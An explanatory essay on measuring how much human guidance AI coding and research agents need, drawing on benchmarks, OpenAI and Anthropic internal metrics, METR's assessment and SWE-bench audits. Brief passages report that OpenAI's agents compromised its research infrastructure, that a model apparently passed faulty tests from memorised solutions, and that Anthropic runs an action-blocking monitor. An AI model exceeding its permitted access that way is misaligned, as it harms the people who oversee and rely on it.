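Small code models may do better starting over than repairing a failed program. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), writing new programs without looking at the failed one worked better than repairing it with the same budget, and test output made results worse for models below 7 billion parameters. Seeing a failed program may keep a weak model on a bad approach, in which case even accurate feedback helps less than starting over.

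*Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) resumed coding agents after they had settled on a wrong solution and found that the content of the feedback mattered. On one task, the score stayed at 0.400 in all five runs with no feedback, generic advice or mismatched feedback, but improved with feedback on the actual error. On another, feedback on the error alone was unreliable, while a diagnosis of its root cause worked in all five runs. Two tasks are very little evidence, but the mismatched feedback is a good control because it separates the effect of the information in a comment from the effect of receiving one.

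### Who plays the researcher

In ConvCodeWorld, GPT-4o plays both the novice and the expert. The novice works from compiler and test output, and the expert also sees the reference solution beside the model's program. Han and colleagues chose GPT-4o partly because it was good at not revealing the reference code, and they checked the expert comments for leaks.

A comment can still describe every necessary change without copying a line of code. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B solved 35.2% of the problems on its first attempt, over 15 percentage points below GPT-4o, but with expert comments and no tests it solved slightly more than GPT-4o (82.8% against 82.3%). This suggests that much of the solution came from the comments. However, feedback from a helper with access to the answer doesn't guarantee success. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), a helper with nearly complete answers gave targeted feedback over several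 rounds, and the models still failed to make full use of it.

Simulated comments cost about 1.5% as much as human ones and are easier to reproduce. Han and colleagues cite earlier studies as evidence that they are good enough substitutes. Later work on τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer, gives reason for caution. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models in the customer's role with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The models were more cooperative than the people and behaved more alike. They also gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. A simulated researcher that behaved the same way would give more help than a real one at the same nominal feedback level.

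*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks also depended on which model played the customer. It varied by up to 9 points, more than most of the guidance gaps in Cybench. Agents scored lower with simulated customers than with real ones on hard tasks, but higher on moderately difficult ones, so applying the same correction to every score would not remove the error.

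*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces training conversations. Its simulated user privately sees the reference solution and the tests, so a separate evaluator sends back any conversation that reveals them. The system also has a weaker and a stronger model attempt the task, and keeps the conversation only if the weaker one struggles and the stronger one succeeds.

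### EscapeBench: counting hints until the agent finishes

An evaluator can also keep helping until the agent succeeds, and score the agent by how much help it needed. *EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2024) does this with 36 text-based room-escape games, in which an agent collects tools and finds unusual uses for them, such as loosening a rusty zipper with soap.

The agent gets a hint after 50 consecutive actions without completing a key step or collecting a new tool. The hint gives the place to go and the exact action to take there, and it stays in the prompt until the agent takes that action. Unlike in expert best-of-N, the evaluator supplies the action.

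| Player | Hints per game | Actions per game | Progress before first hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4.3 | 258 | 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.0 | 690 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 10.3 | 724 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 | 1,543 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.2 | 1,950 | 7 |

These are old models, but the hint count can still separate models that would all score zero if they had to escape unaided, because every player finishes. Each hint also gives away exactly one step, so hints are a more regular unit of help than comments, which can be any length.

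The size of that unit is also a weakness. In graduated prompting of human learners, a tester starts with a weak hint and strengthens it as needed. EscapeBench gives the answer immediately, so an agent that needed only a small hint counts the same as one that had no idea. The rule also rewards wandering, because an agent that happens to pick up a tool resets the count. GPT-4o's average fell from 10.3 hints to 5.0 with a scaffold that keeps a list of unsolved tasks and considers possible uses for each tool, so the hint count depends on the scaffold as much as on the model.

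The human figure may not be fully comparable, because people may have received hints sooner than the agents did. At 50 actions per hint, 4.3 hints would account for about 216 of the 258 actions. The remaining 42 or so would be barely enough for some 34 key steps and the collection of tools.

### Help with choosing a question and help with answering it

In all these tasks, someone else has already decided what the agent should do. *Aligning Autoresearch* also tests help from real researchers in making that decision. Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 has to build a benchmark of ten tasks for AI research agents and revise it over ten iterations. After each iteration, other agents try to solve the tasks, and a panel of five AI judges checks whether the benchmark is valid, correct, feasible and useful. The aim is a sound benchmark on which the solvers score low.

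Li, Jin and colleagues compare four conditions:

- The agent gets only general rules and chooses its own topic.
- A person states in one sentence what the benchmark should measure.
- A person writes a detailed specification, which also covers much of how to measure it, and selects the source material.
- A person does all this and also gives advice between iterations.

One topic, Rebuttal Bench, concerns whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. Another, Graveyard Bench, tests whether an agent avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed. The table shows the scores of two solvers that did not help build the benchmarks, so lower scores are better for the builder.

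| Benchmark | Human direction | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own topic | None | 80 | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench | One sentence | 81 | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Detailed | 39.1 | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench | One sentence | 75.4 | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench | Detailed | 52 | 84.4 |

Li, Jin and colleagues conclude that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in ideation. In their results, agents clearly do better with detailed direction before the run, but much of that direction concerns method. For Nemotron, being told the topic made almost no difference on Rebuttal Bench, and the details then lowered the score by 42 points. The topic and the details had more equal effects on Claude Opus 5's scores, with drops of 15 and 17 points on Rebuttal Bench and 7 and 6 on Graveyard Bench.

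The first drop is hard to interpret because the benchmarks cover different topics and the condition without direction was run only once. The second comparison keeps the topic fixed but adds instructions and selected sources together. A run with the sources and only the one-sentence instruction would show whether the agent had lacked the instructions or the sources.

The comparison that tests help during the work is cleaner. On a third topic, finding bugs that silently make a trained model worse, the agent seemed stuck after five iterations, with Muse Spark still scoring above 92 as a solver. Li, Jin and colleagues then split the run into two copies and let one continue without help. They told the other to give the solver a job that takes several hours, build the tasks from complete files instead of excerpts, and grade by testing how the repaired code behaves. None of these instructions changed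 what the benchmark measured.

| Solver | Continued alone | With advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1 | 64.2 | −23.9 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 85.6 | 54.2 | −31.4 |
| Nemotron | 83.8 | 48.8 | −35.0 |

The copy that continued alone serves as a control, which ConvCodeWorld lacks. It started from the same point and got the same number of further iterations, so extra attempts cannot explain the difference. At least for this agent, advice on carrying out a fixed idea helped a great deal. However, the evidence comes from one split of one run, with ten tasks per benchmark, and Muse Spark also judged quality. The researcher wrote the advice after seeing where the agent was stuck, so another researcher might have given better or worse advice at the same level.

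## OpenAI and Anthropic: recording how much human help research work needed

Researchers at AI companies hand much of their daily work to agents and correct them along the way. They don't set the amount of help in advance, and they don't normally repeat a task without it. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures from such work. The tasks are more realistic than those in any benchmark, but the figures measure how much help people gave, which can differ a lot from how much the agents needed.

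### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The definition therefore assumes two kinds of human help: specifying the task clearly and directing the work.

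The evidence comes from coding agents used in OpenAI's research organization between January and July. The tasks were whatever researchers asked the agents to do, where "researcher" covers everyone in the organization, including those who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI kept only tasks whose outcome it could establish and grouped them by the estimated time a person would take.

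Success rates generally rose in several of these groups, but the agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on complex tasks. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour group involved at least one intervention. A task with one short correction counts the same here as one where a researcher reworked the plan five times.

The figure is also a share of the successes, which makes it easy to misread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents attempt 100 tasks:

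| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher stepped in | 38 | 22 | 60 |
| Nobody stepped in | 32 | 8 | 40 |

Of the 70 successes, 38 (54%) involved an intervention, which fits OpenAI's description. The success rate was 63% with an intervention and 80% without one, a "guidance gap" of −17 points. This gap doesn't measure whether the help worked, because researchers tend to step in when an agent is in trouble, so the two rows contain different tasks.

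The unguided score would be the success rate if nobody had stepped in on any of the 100 tasks. The 32 unaided successes count toward it, but the other 60 tasks could have gone either way. If $Y=1$ means that a task succeeded and $H=1$ that somebody stepped in, the unguided score $s(m,0)$ satisfies

$$P(Y=1, H=0) \;\le\; s(m,0) \;\le\; P(Y=1, H=0) + P(H=1).$$

Here the limits are 32% and 92%. If no intervention spoiled a run that would have succeeded, the 22 failures would have failed anyway and the upper limit falls to 70%, which still leaves a very wide range. OpenAI's finding implies only that, for 4–8 hour tasks, the lower limit is less than half the overall success rate.

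The rising success rates could mean that the agents got better at working alone or that researchers got better at steering them. Counting only the runs without human help would not settle the question, because which runs those are depends on when researchers choose to step in. If a researcher corrects an agent at the first sign of trouble, there is no way to tell from the record whether the agent would have recovered on its own.

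### Six levels of automation at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. To measure the first, Anthropic built a prototype called the R&D Automation Index.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy by their tasks. Epoch AI wrote a similar list of more than sixty tasks for AI research alone, such as monitoring a training run, and rated how far current AI automates each one:

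| Level | Name | Division of the work |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | The AI adds nothing. |
| AL1 | Marginal | The AI is occasionally handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text, but the work goes on as before. |
| AL2 | Assists | The AI speeds up or improves parts of the task. A person mostly drives and reviews everything. |
| AL3 | Collaborates | The AI does large parts under close direction. A person makes the decisions and puts the parts together. |
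| AL4 | Leads | The AI completes most of the task from a high-level request. A person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. |
| AL5 | Autonomous | The AI does the task from beginning to end with little or no human involvement. |

A higher number means less help, the reverse of the assistance levels in most benchmarks. The rater also assigns the level after the work is done, whereas benchmark evaluators choose it beforehand.

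Anthropic had its own models rate its AI research and development work using internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude led less than 1% of this work in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5. At least 64% was therefore at AL3, where people still make the decisions.

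A task can be rated AL4 even if the researcher helped a lot. For example, a researcher might ask Claude to find out why a training run is slow. If Claude traces the problem to the code that loads the data, writes a fix and tests it, the job is AL4 even if the researcher redirects Claude twice before approving the result. The same job would be AL3 if the researcher had chosen what to measure and which fix to try, though that might not have taken any more messages. OpenAI counts interventions, while Anthropic's index classifies tasks by who did most of the work, so a task that Anthropic would class as "led" by Claude could still belong with the half of OpenAI's tasks that involved an intervention.

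The absence of AL5 is also hard to interpret. Mint describes this level as one where the system identifies a problem, decides what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without human involvement. By this definition, a company that requires a person to approve every deployment has no work at AL5, even if the approvals never change anything.

The rise to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss, but its exact size depends on how tasks are weighted and where the line between neighboring levels is drawn. If Claude leads five one-hour repairs but only collaborates on five nine-hour experiments, it leads half of the tasks but only 10% of the hours. And if many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest reduction in supervision could move a large share of them to AL4. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective" and suggests internal benchmarks as one way to improve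 them.

Having Anthropic's models rate work done by Anthropic's models could bias the ratings. The models may give Claude too much credit, or miss help that nobody wrote down, such as a conversation at a desk. A constant bias would affect February and August equally and leave the trend roughly intact. But if agents wrote more of the documentation in August, the records would cover their contribution more fully and the researcher's less fully. Asking the people involved to rate a random sample of the same tasks would show how serious the bias is.

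### Why people step in

An agent might find the right version of a library after three hours of trying, but a researcher who knows the answer will type it in ten seconds. The agent finishes sooner with this help but did not need it. Researchers also intervene out of habit, for example by continuing to review every change after the changes have become reliable. An agent may also need help and not get it because the researcher is asleep.

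People also have less time to watch each agent when they run several at once, so interventions per task could fall even if the model stayed the same. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, up from less than one before June.

Some interventions are not meant as help. At Anthropic, an automatic monitor checks every agent action before it runs. Mint reports that in August the monitor analyzed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person. Blocking an action may prevent harm, but it doesn't show the agent how to do the task. If these blocks were counted together with researchers' advice, agents would look more dependent whenever a company tightened its rules. OpenAI tightened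 its rules in July after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, so differences between months can reflect changes in the rules as well as in the model.

People give much of their help before the agent starts, so it never counts as an intervention. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool Claude Code, finds that people typically make most decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most decisions about how to do it. Claude also does more work per instruction for people who know the field better. One likely reason is that experts give clearer instructions, though they may also choose tasks that suit the agent or feel more confident leaving it alone. Two people using the same model could therefore record quite different amounts of help.

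The tasks change too. OpenAI reports that researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which can make agents seem to need more help when they actually need less. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Month | Short tasks | With intervention | Long tasks | With intervention | All tasks with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 90 | 20% | 10 | 70% | 25% |
| July | 40 | 15% | 60 | 60% | 42% |

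The intervention rate falls for both kinds of task, but the overall rate rises because people delegate more long tasks. OpenAI's grouping by length mostly avoids this problem, but not completely, because the six-hour tasks that people delegate in July may be harder than those they delegated in January. Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes also means the results cover less of the research work, since the value of a research idea is often harder to recognize than a failed test.

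### METR's outside assessment

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the 11-week investigation found that people remained in control of the research and that much of the acceleration came from their use of AI as a research assistant. METR also saw some signs that "fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

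This supports the view that approval rules alone don't explain the lack of AL5 work. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised an analysis from Anthropic in the following weeks.

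METR's largest numbers concern how much AI helps people rather than how much human help agents need. In informal polls and interviews reported by The Indian Express, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Scores on the company's capability index had grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Even a very large productivity gain does not show that agents need little help, because a laboratory that would lose most of its speed without agents could still come to a complete stop without people.

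Outsiders cannot check much of this and have to rely on METR's judgment. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish says the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which may be a good reason to withhold them.

### Withholding some of the help

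To learn how much help the agents needed, a company would have to withhold some of it at random. When a researcher wrote a message to help an agent, the software would, in randomly chosen cases, copy the agent's whole working state before delivering the message. One copy would get the message and the other would continue without it. The researcher would lose nothing, since the helped copy would still be available, and the company would pay only for the extra computing. Li and colleagues did this once, by hand, when they split their stalled benchmark-building run in two.

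In the example with 100 tasks, suppose the copies without help succeed 25% of the time. Then 15 of the 60 tasks with an intervention would have succeeded without it. Adding these to the 32 tasks that succeeded with no intervention gives an unguided score of 47%, rather than a range of 32% to 92%. The actual success rate was 70%, so the guidance gap is 23 points. With 200 such splits, the 25% figure would be accurate to within about 6 points. This looks feasible for OpenAI, whose chart of success over time omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

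The two copies need the same time limit and a grader that doesn't know which copy got the message, and the copy without help must receive no further human messages. Copying fails when the agent has already changed something outside its own environment, such as a shared database. In those cases the software could delay a random share of the messages by an hour and record whether the agent recovers by itself. The experiment would have to exclude safety reviews, because they are meant to stop harmful actions whether or not the agent could finish the task.

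Splitting runs this way measures the value of interventions but not of the original request, which researchers may leave vague because they expect to correct the agent later. To test the request's value, the company could ask some researchers, chosen at random, to write down everything they think the agent will need before it starts and then not intervene.

A comparison over time also needs a fixed set of tasks that every new model attempts without help, using the same tools and budget. Internal tasks would suit this well if the company kept their solutions out of the training data. The daily records would be more useful if the company published the length and purpose of each intervention and separated advice from approvals and blocks. Where a person only chose among the agent's proposals, the company could even publish the size of the intervention in bits.

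## What a gap between guided and unguided scores shows

Benchmarks can compare an agent's scores with and without help, whereas a company's records of daily work include no run without help. Even in benchmarks, the gap between the two scores can have several causes, partly because many designs change something else along with the help.

| Benchmark and agent | Help supplied | Left to the agent | Gap | What else changed |
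|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, GPT-4 | Facts about the database | Writing the query | +20.0 points | Nothing reported |
| CORE-Bench, GPT-4o with CORE-Agent | Dockerfile | Running the code, reading the output | +36.3 points | Advice in the prompt |
| Cybench, eight models | Guiding questions | All the technical work | −2.5 to +7.5 points | Number and division of steps |
| CyberGym, GPT-4.1 | Description of the flaw | Triggering the flaw | +5.9 points | The agent learned which flaw counts |
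| ScienceAgentBench, 17 pairings | Expert notes | Writing the program | +1.3 points on average | Nothing reported |
| SciCode, ten models | Scientific background | Writing each function | +4.5 to +10.8 points | Nothing reported |
| LLM Speedrunning, o3-mini | Pseudocode | Writing and testing the code | At least +21 points of speedup recovered | Planning advice left out |
| InnovatorBench, Claude Sonnet 4 | Reference solution | Implementing it | −10.1 points of score | Nothing reported |
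| *Memphis*, Sol | Page of practical advice | Buying parts, directing workers | +8.5 lamps per trial | Nothing reported |
| ConvCodeWorld, GPT-4o | Test results and expert comments | Revising the program | +35.4 points | Up to ten further attempts |

The DeepMind tasks are not in the table because expert help on them is measured in bits rather than with a second score. In half of the rows, something other than the intended help changed. The rows also can't be ranked by gap size, because their units differ and a Dockerfile saves the agent far more work than a question about a file name.

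### Six reasons for a positive gap

A score can rise with help for at least six reasons, and each calls for a different control run.

| Possible reason | Control run | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The help bypassed a skill the agent lacks | Supply every fact the step requires but leave the step to the agent | The agent still fails |
| It supplied missing knowledge | Ask the model for the fact outside the task | The model doesn't know it |
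| It shortened a search | Give a much larger budget and no hint | The agent finds the answer itself |
| It increased effort | Equalize the budgets and add an irrelevant hint of equal length | The gap disappears |
| It clarified the task | Add only requirements that the grader enforces and the statement omits | Most of the gain remains |
| It gave the answer away | Give the hint to a much weaker model | That model passes too |

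One paper in CORE-Bench has code that needed version 0.6 of a network library. Suppose an agent fails on its own but passes once it has the version number. If it can name that version when asked directly, it had the knowledge and failed to use it. If it succeeds without the hint when given ten times the budget, the hint saved it a search. If it instead fails even with the version number but passes with the Dockerfile, it probably can't do some other part of the setup.

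Siegel and colleagues ran one of these controls on CORE-Bench by raising the spending limit, and the result suggests that a somewhat longer search would close little of the gap between Medium and Hard scores.

A control with an irrelevant hint or question shows what a longer prompt or an interruption does by itself. Random text of the right length may confuse the agent, which would make the real hint look better than it is. A note from another task in the same field has the right style, but the agent may follow it. Neutral text, such as general facts about the field, is safer. For guiding questions, the evaluator could ask "What have you found so far?" as often as they would ask the real questions. This control doesn't equalize the number of steps, so the evaluator has to do that separately.

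Several of these reasons can explain a gap at once. Chen and colleagues list three kinds of material in ScienceAgentBench's expert notes: explanations of terms, formulas for the analysis and examples of how to use programming tools. An explanation might clarify the instruction, a formula might supply knowledge, and an example might save the agent a search through documentation. Testing agents with one kind of material at a time would separate these effects better than a single run with all the notes.

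### Correct solutions that the grader rejects

An agent may fail an unguided task because the task itself is faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of these problems had faults in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable person.

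That is 82 problems. In 49 of them (35.5% of all 138), the tests require an implementation detail that a correct solution doesn't need. In 26 (18.8%), they check for functions that the description doesn't mention, and the other 7 (5.1%) have various faults.

One of the 49 requires a change to pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, so that it reads type hints. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the description. An agent that solves the problem but gives its function another name fails with an import error before the tests check what its code does. In an example of the second fault, the tests cover three bugs in a mathematical function, but the description covers only one.

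Suppose an agent can solve every problem in the set except these 82. Its unguided score is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. If hints then supply the missing name or requirement for each of the 82, its score rises to 100%. The guidance gap is 16.4 points, even though the agent lacked no skill. This case is simplified, since some of the 82 may just be very hard. But the best published score at the time was 80.9%, so faults of this kind could have accounted for much of the remaining 19.1 points.

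A model can also pass a faulty test by remembering the solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them has tests that require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem description omits. The model's reasoning included the detail that this parameter appeared around version 4.1 of the web framework Django.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, whose creators had added handwritten requirements to the task descriptions. After a second audit, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken too. Software agents and researchers counted 200 broken tasks out of 731, and a separate group of engineers counted 249. Some had the opposite fault, tests so lenient that an incomplete solution passes, which can inflate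 the score at every assistance level.

### How much a hint should reveal

A hint that supplies the name `get_annotation` repairs the task, but a hint that also explains how the function works does part of the task for the agent. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) looks for the boundary between these two kinds of hint by testing hints made from identifiers, which are the names of functions, classes, files and other parts of a program. A benchmark designer has to choose which identifiers to reveal (selection) and how much to reveal about each one (projection).

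The study's proposed selection rule, DefUse, compares the code and tests before and after the human solution. It keeps a new name only if the code defines it and the tests use it, or the other way round. `get_annotation` would qualify, but a helper function called only by the human's code would not. The three broader rules come from existing benchmarks. Doc2Feat keeps new names that occur in both the code and the tests, FEA keeps all newly defined components, and the study's imitation of SWE-bench Pro's rule reveals the most.

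The next table shows how many of 131 SWE-bench Pro tasks were solved. Along with each name, the hint gives the kind of object, the file where it belongs and, for a function, its inputs.

| Selection rule | Identifiers per task | GPT-5.6 Luna | MiniMax M2.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0 | 77 | 8 | 11 |
| DefUse | 1.2 | 91 | 20 | 17 |
| Doc2Feat | 4.8 | 92 | 21 | 26 |
| FEA | 7.7 | 94 | 27 | 27 |
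| SWE-bench Pro | 17.2 | 95 | 29 | 29 |

The DefUse hints accounted for 14 of Luna's 18 extra tasks, 12 of MiniMax's 21 and 6 of DeepSeek's 18. According to the study, a name outside the DefUse set cannot cause a correct solution to fail. If so, Luna mostly needed the task clarified, while the two weaker models also used those other names as a rough outline of the solution.

These differences are uncertain because each model had only one run per task under each rule. The study also ran the tasks without a hint a second time, for a comparison in which the hints contained only names, and Luna then solved 85 instead of 77. An eight-task difference between two identical conditions is more than half of the gain from DefUse. The DefUse hint is also empty for about half of the 131 tasks, so any change on those must be chance. (The results on another benchmark, FEA-Bench, are no check on this. All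 15 of them are identical in the two comparisons, which looks like a copying error.)

The second choice is how much to reveal about each name. One task involves Ansible, a program for managing computers. The agent has to add a function that chooses a suitable language setting. A hint that the study calls a Declaration gives the function's name, its inputs and the file to put it in. The full hint is 13 times as long and also specifies the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise.

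To compare these options, the study used 68 SWE-bench Pro tasks and revealed details only about the names that DefUse selects.

| What the hint reveals | GPT-5.6 Luna | MiniMax M2.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38 | 2 | 7 |
| Name | 37 | 7 | 15 |
| Name and kind of object | 37 | 8 | 14 |
| Declaration | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Declaration and a one-sentence description | 45 | 11 | 11 |
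| Declaration and a full description | 39 | 16 | 19 |

If the Declaration makes the task clear, each gap can be split into the effect of clarification and the effect of the description. MiniMax gained eight tasks from clarification and six more from the description. Luna gained 12 from clarification but lost 11 when the description was added, so comparing only the first and last rows would show a gap of one task and miss both changes.

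The effect of the descriptions is less certain than the table suggests. In a separate test, DeepSeek solved 49 of the same 68 tasks with the Declaration and both descriptions, compared with 19 in the table's last row. The hints nominally contained the same information but were laid out differently, and *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* warns against comparing the two results. Either the layout has a large effect or something else differed between the runs.

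The study also used Luna to rate each part of a hint from 0 to 3 for necessity (how hard it is to work out without the reference solution), disclosure (how much of the solution it contains) and guidance (how far it directs the agent's actions).

| Part of the hint | Necessity | Disclosure | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function's inputs | 2.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Name | 1.88 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| File path | 1.19 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
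| One-sentence description | 1.19 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Paragraph on behavior | 1.82 | 1.81 | 1.68 |

By these ratings, the paragraph is about as necessary as the name but reveals much more. However, the zeros partly reflect how the scale is defined, since it counts names, locations and inputs as no disclosure. A function's inputs can reveal a design decision. In the Ansible task, for instance, they show that the caller can pass a list of preferred settings. The ratings are also less reliable for descriptions, where three repeated ratings agreed only 41–42% of the time, compared with 94% for a function's inputs.

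Not every description gives away the solution. If the hidden tests check which error the Ansible function raises and the task statement omits it, the agent needs that detail as much as it needs the name. DefUse deals with unstated names but not with unstated behavior, which was the fault in 26 of the problems that OpenAI audited. A designer would have to compare each sentence of the description with the tests and keep only what the tests enforce.

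It is better to put such clarifications in the basic task statement, so that the unguided agent gets them too. Chen and colleagues did this to some extent in ScienceAgentBench, revising 41 of the instructions and removing three tasks after expert review. This may be one reason the optional notes added so little.

### When help lowers the score

An agent that scores lower with guidance than without it is often weak at using advice, because an agent that could recognize and ignore a bad hint would do no worse with it, apart from chance and any difference in budget. The hint may steer the agent from a method it can carry out to a better one it can't, as seems to have happened with some specialist libraries in ScienceAgentBench. The hint may also be wrong or lead the agent to stop too early.

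When an agent scores lower with a hint than without one, an irrelevant hint of equal length would show whether the extra text caused the drop. A person can follow the original hint to check that it is correct and complete. The evaluator can also let the agent finish without the hint, then show it the hint and allow a revision. If the agent replaces a working solution with a broken one, it judged the advice poorly. A comparison run should allow a revision without any hint.

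In *Between Spoilers and Guesswork*, DeepSeek solved 11 of 26 tasks from the benchmark SWE-rebench without a hint, but only 2 with the Declarations that Doc2Feat selects. When given only the names of the same objects, it solved 11, compared with 12 in the matching run without a hint, so the names did not cause the drop. The file paths or inputs in the Declarations may have misled DeepSeek, or something may have gone wrong in the first set of runs. MiniMax solved 8 tasks without a hint and 9 with the same Declarations, which makes a general fault in the hints less likely.

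### Zero gaps at the floor, in the middle and at the ceiling

If an agent scores close to 0% with and without help, it may lack several things and have received only one of them, as GPT-4o did with its advertising plan in *The Agent's First Day*. The next step is to give more help or combine two hints. If the agent scores close to 100% both ways, it hardly needed the help, so the evaluator has to find harder tasks or remove something from the basic materials.

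If an agent fails all 40 tasks both with and without a hint, or passes all 40 both times, the hint may still have had an effect. An agent that fails all 40 could have a true success rate of up to 7.2%, by the usual 95% standard, because $(1-0.072)^{40}$ is about 0.05. The hint might therefore have raised the rate from 0.1% to 7% without producing a single success. Similarly, an agent that passes all 40 could have a true rate as low as 92.8%, so a hint could have made an already good agent more reliable without changing its score.

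When scores are near neither end of the scale, a zero gap can mean that the hint was irrelevant, that the agent already knew what was in it, or that gains and losses canceled out. On Cybench, o1-preview solved four tasks in each mode, but Stanford CRFM's results by task show that it solved It Has Begun only with guidance and Dynastic only without it.

### Equal gaps in points and in odds

A rise of 10 points doubles a score of 10% but is a much smaller relative change at 45%. A common way to compare gaps at different starting points is to use odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If $s_0$ is the unguided score and $s_1$ the guided score, the difference in log-odds is

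$$\Delta = \ln\frac{s_1}{1-s_1} - \ln\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}.$$

For three gaps of 10 points, it gives the following results.

| Unguided | Guided | Odds before | Odds after | Odds multiplied by | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 1 to 9 | 1 to 4 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| 45% | 55% | 9 to 11 | 11 to 9 | 1.49 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 90% | 4 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 2.25 | 0.81 |

The first and last gaps are equal in log-odds because one doubles the success rate and the other halves the failure rate. The middle gap is half as large.

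In BIRD, the added knowledge raised GPT-4's score by 20.0 points from 35%, and the humans' score by 20.6 points from 72%. In log-odds, the gains are 0.82 and 1.62. The humans corrected about three quarters of their failures and GPT-4 corrected less than a third, so the humans made much better use of the same knowledge than the difference in points suggests.

Log-odds suit a hint that makes every task somewhat easier. They are less suited to a hint that supplies a missing name, because it can take a task from impossible to certain. Suppose 10 of 100 tasks fail only because the agent lacks a name, and its results on the other 90 are fixed. Supplying the names adds 10 percentage points whether the agent started at 10%, 45% or 80%, but the change in log-odds differs across these cases, which wrongly suggests that the hint worked better in some than in others. Log-odds are also undefined at 0%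 and 100%. It makes sense to report the gap in both percentage points and log-odds, and to use log-odds mainly when the starting scores are far apart.

### Forty tasks compared one by one

Because both levels use the same tasks, an evaluator can compare guided and unguided results task by task. The following are Stanford CRFM's results for GPT-4o on the 40 Cybench tasks, with one attempt in each mode.

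| | Solved with guidance | Failed with guidance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without guidance | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Failed without guidance | 3 | 32 | 35 |
| Total | 7 | 33 | 40 |

Let $b$ be the number of tasks solved only with help, $c$ the number solved only without it and $n$ the total. The gap is

$$g = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{3-1}{40} = 5 \text{ points}.$$

The other 36 tasks do not contribute to the gap. If guidance made no difference, each of the four changed results would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as three to one would then be 10 in 16, or 63%, so this gap is no evidence that guidance helped.

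The approximate standard error of a paired gap is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{3.9}}{40} \approx 4.9 \text{ points}.$$

If the two scores came from different sets of 40 tasks, the standard error would be about 8 points. Using the same tasks for both scores therefore removes much of the noise, but not enough here. If no task is lost (solved only without guidance), at least six must be gained (solved only with guidance) for the gap to pass the usual 5% significance threshold (five gives 6.3% and six gives 3.1%). With one loss, it takes eight gains. The smallest gap a 40-task benchmark can detect is therefore 15 points, and that requires no losses. None of the eight models' single-attempt gaps on Cybench was larger than 7.5 points.

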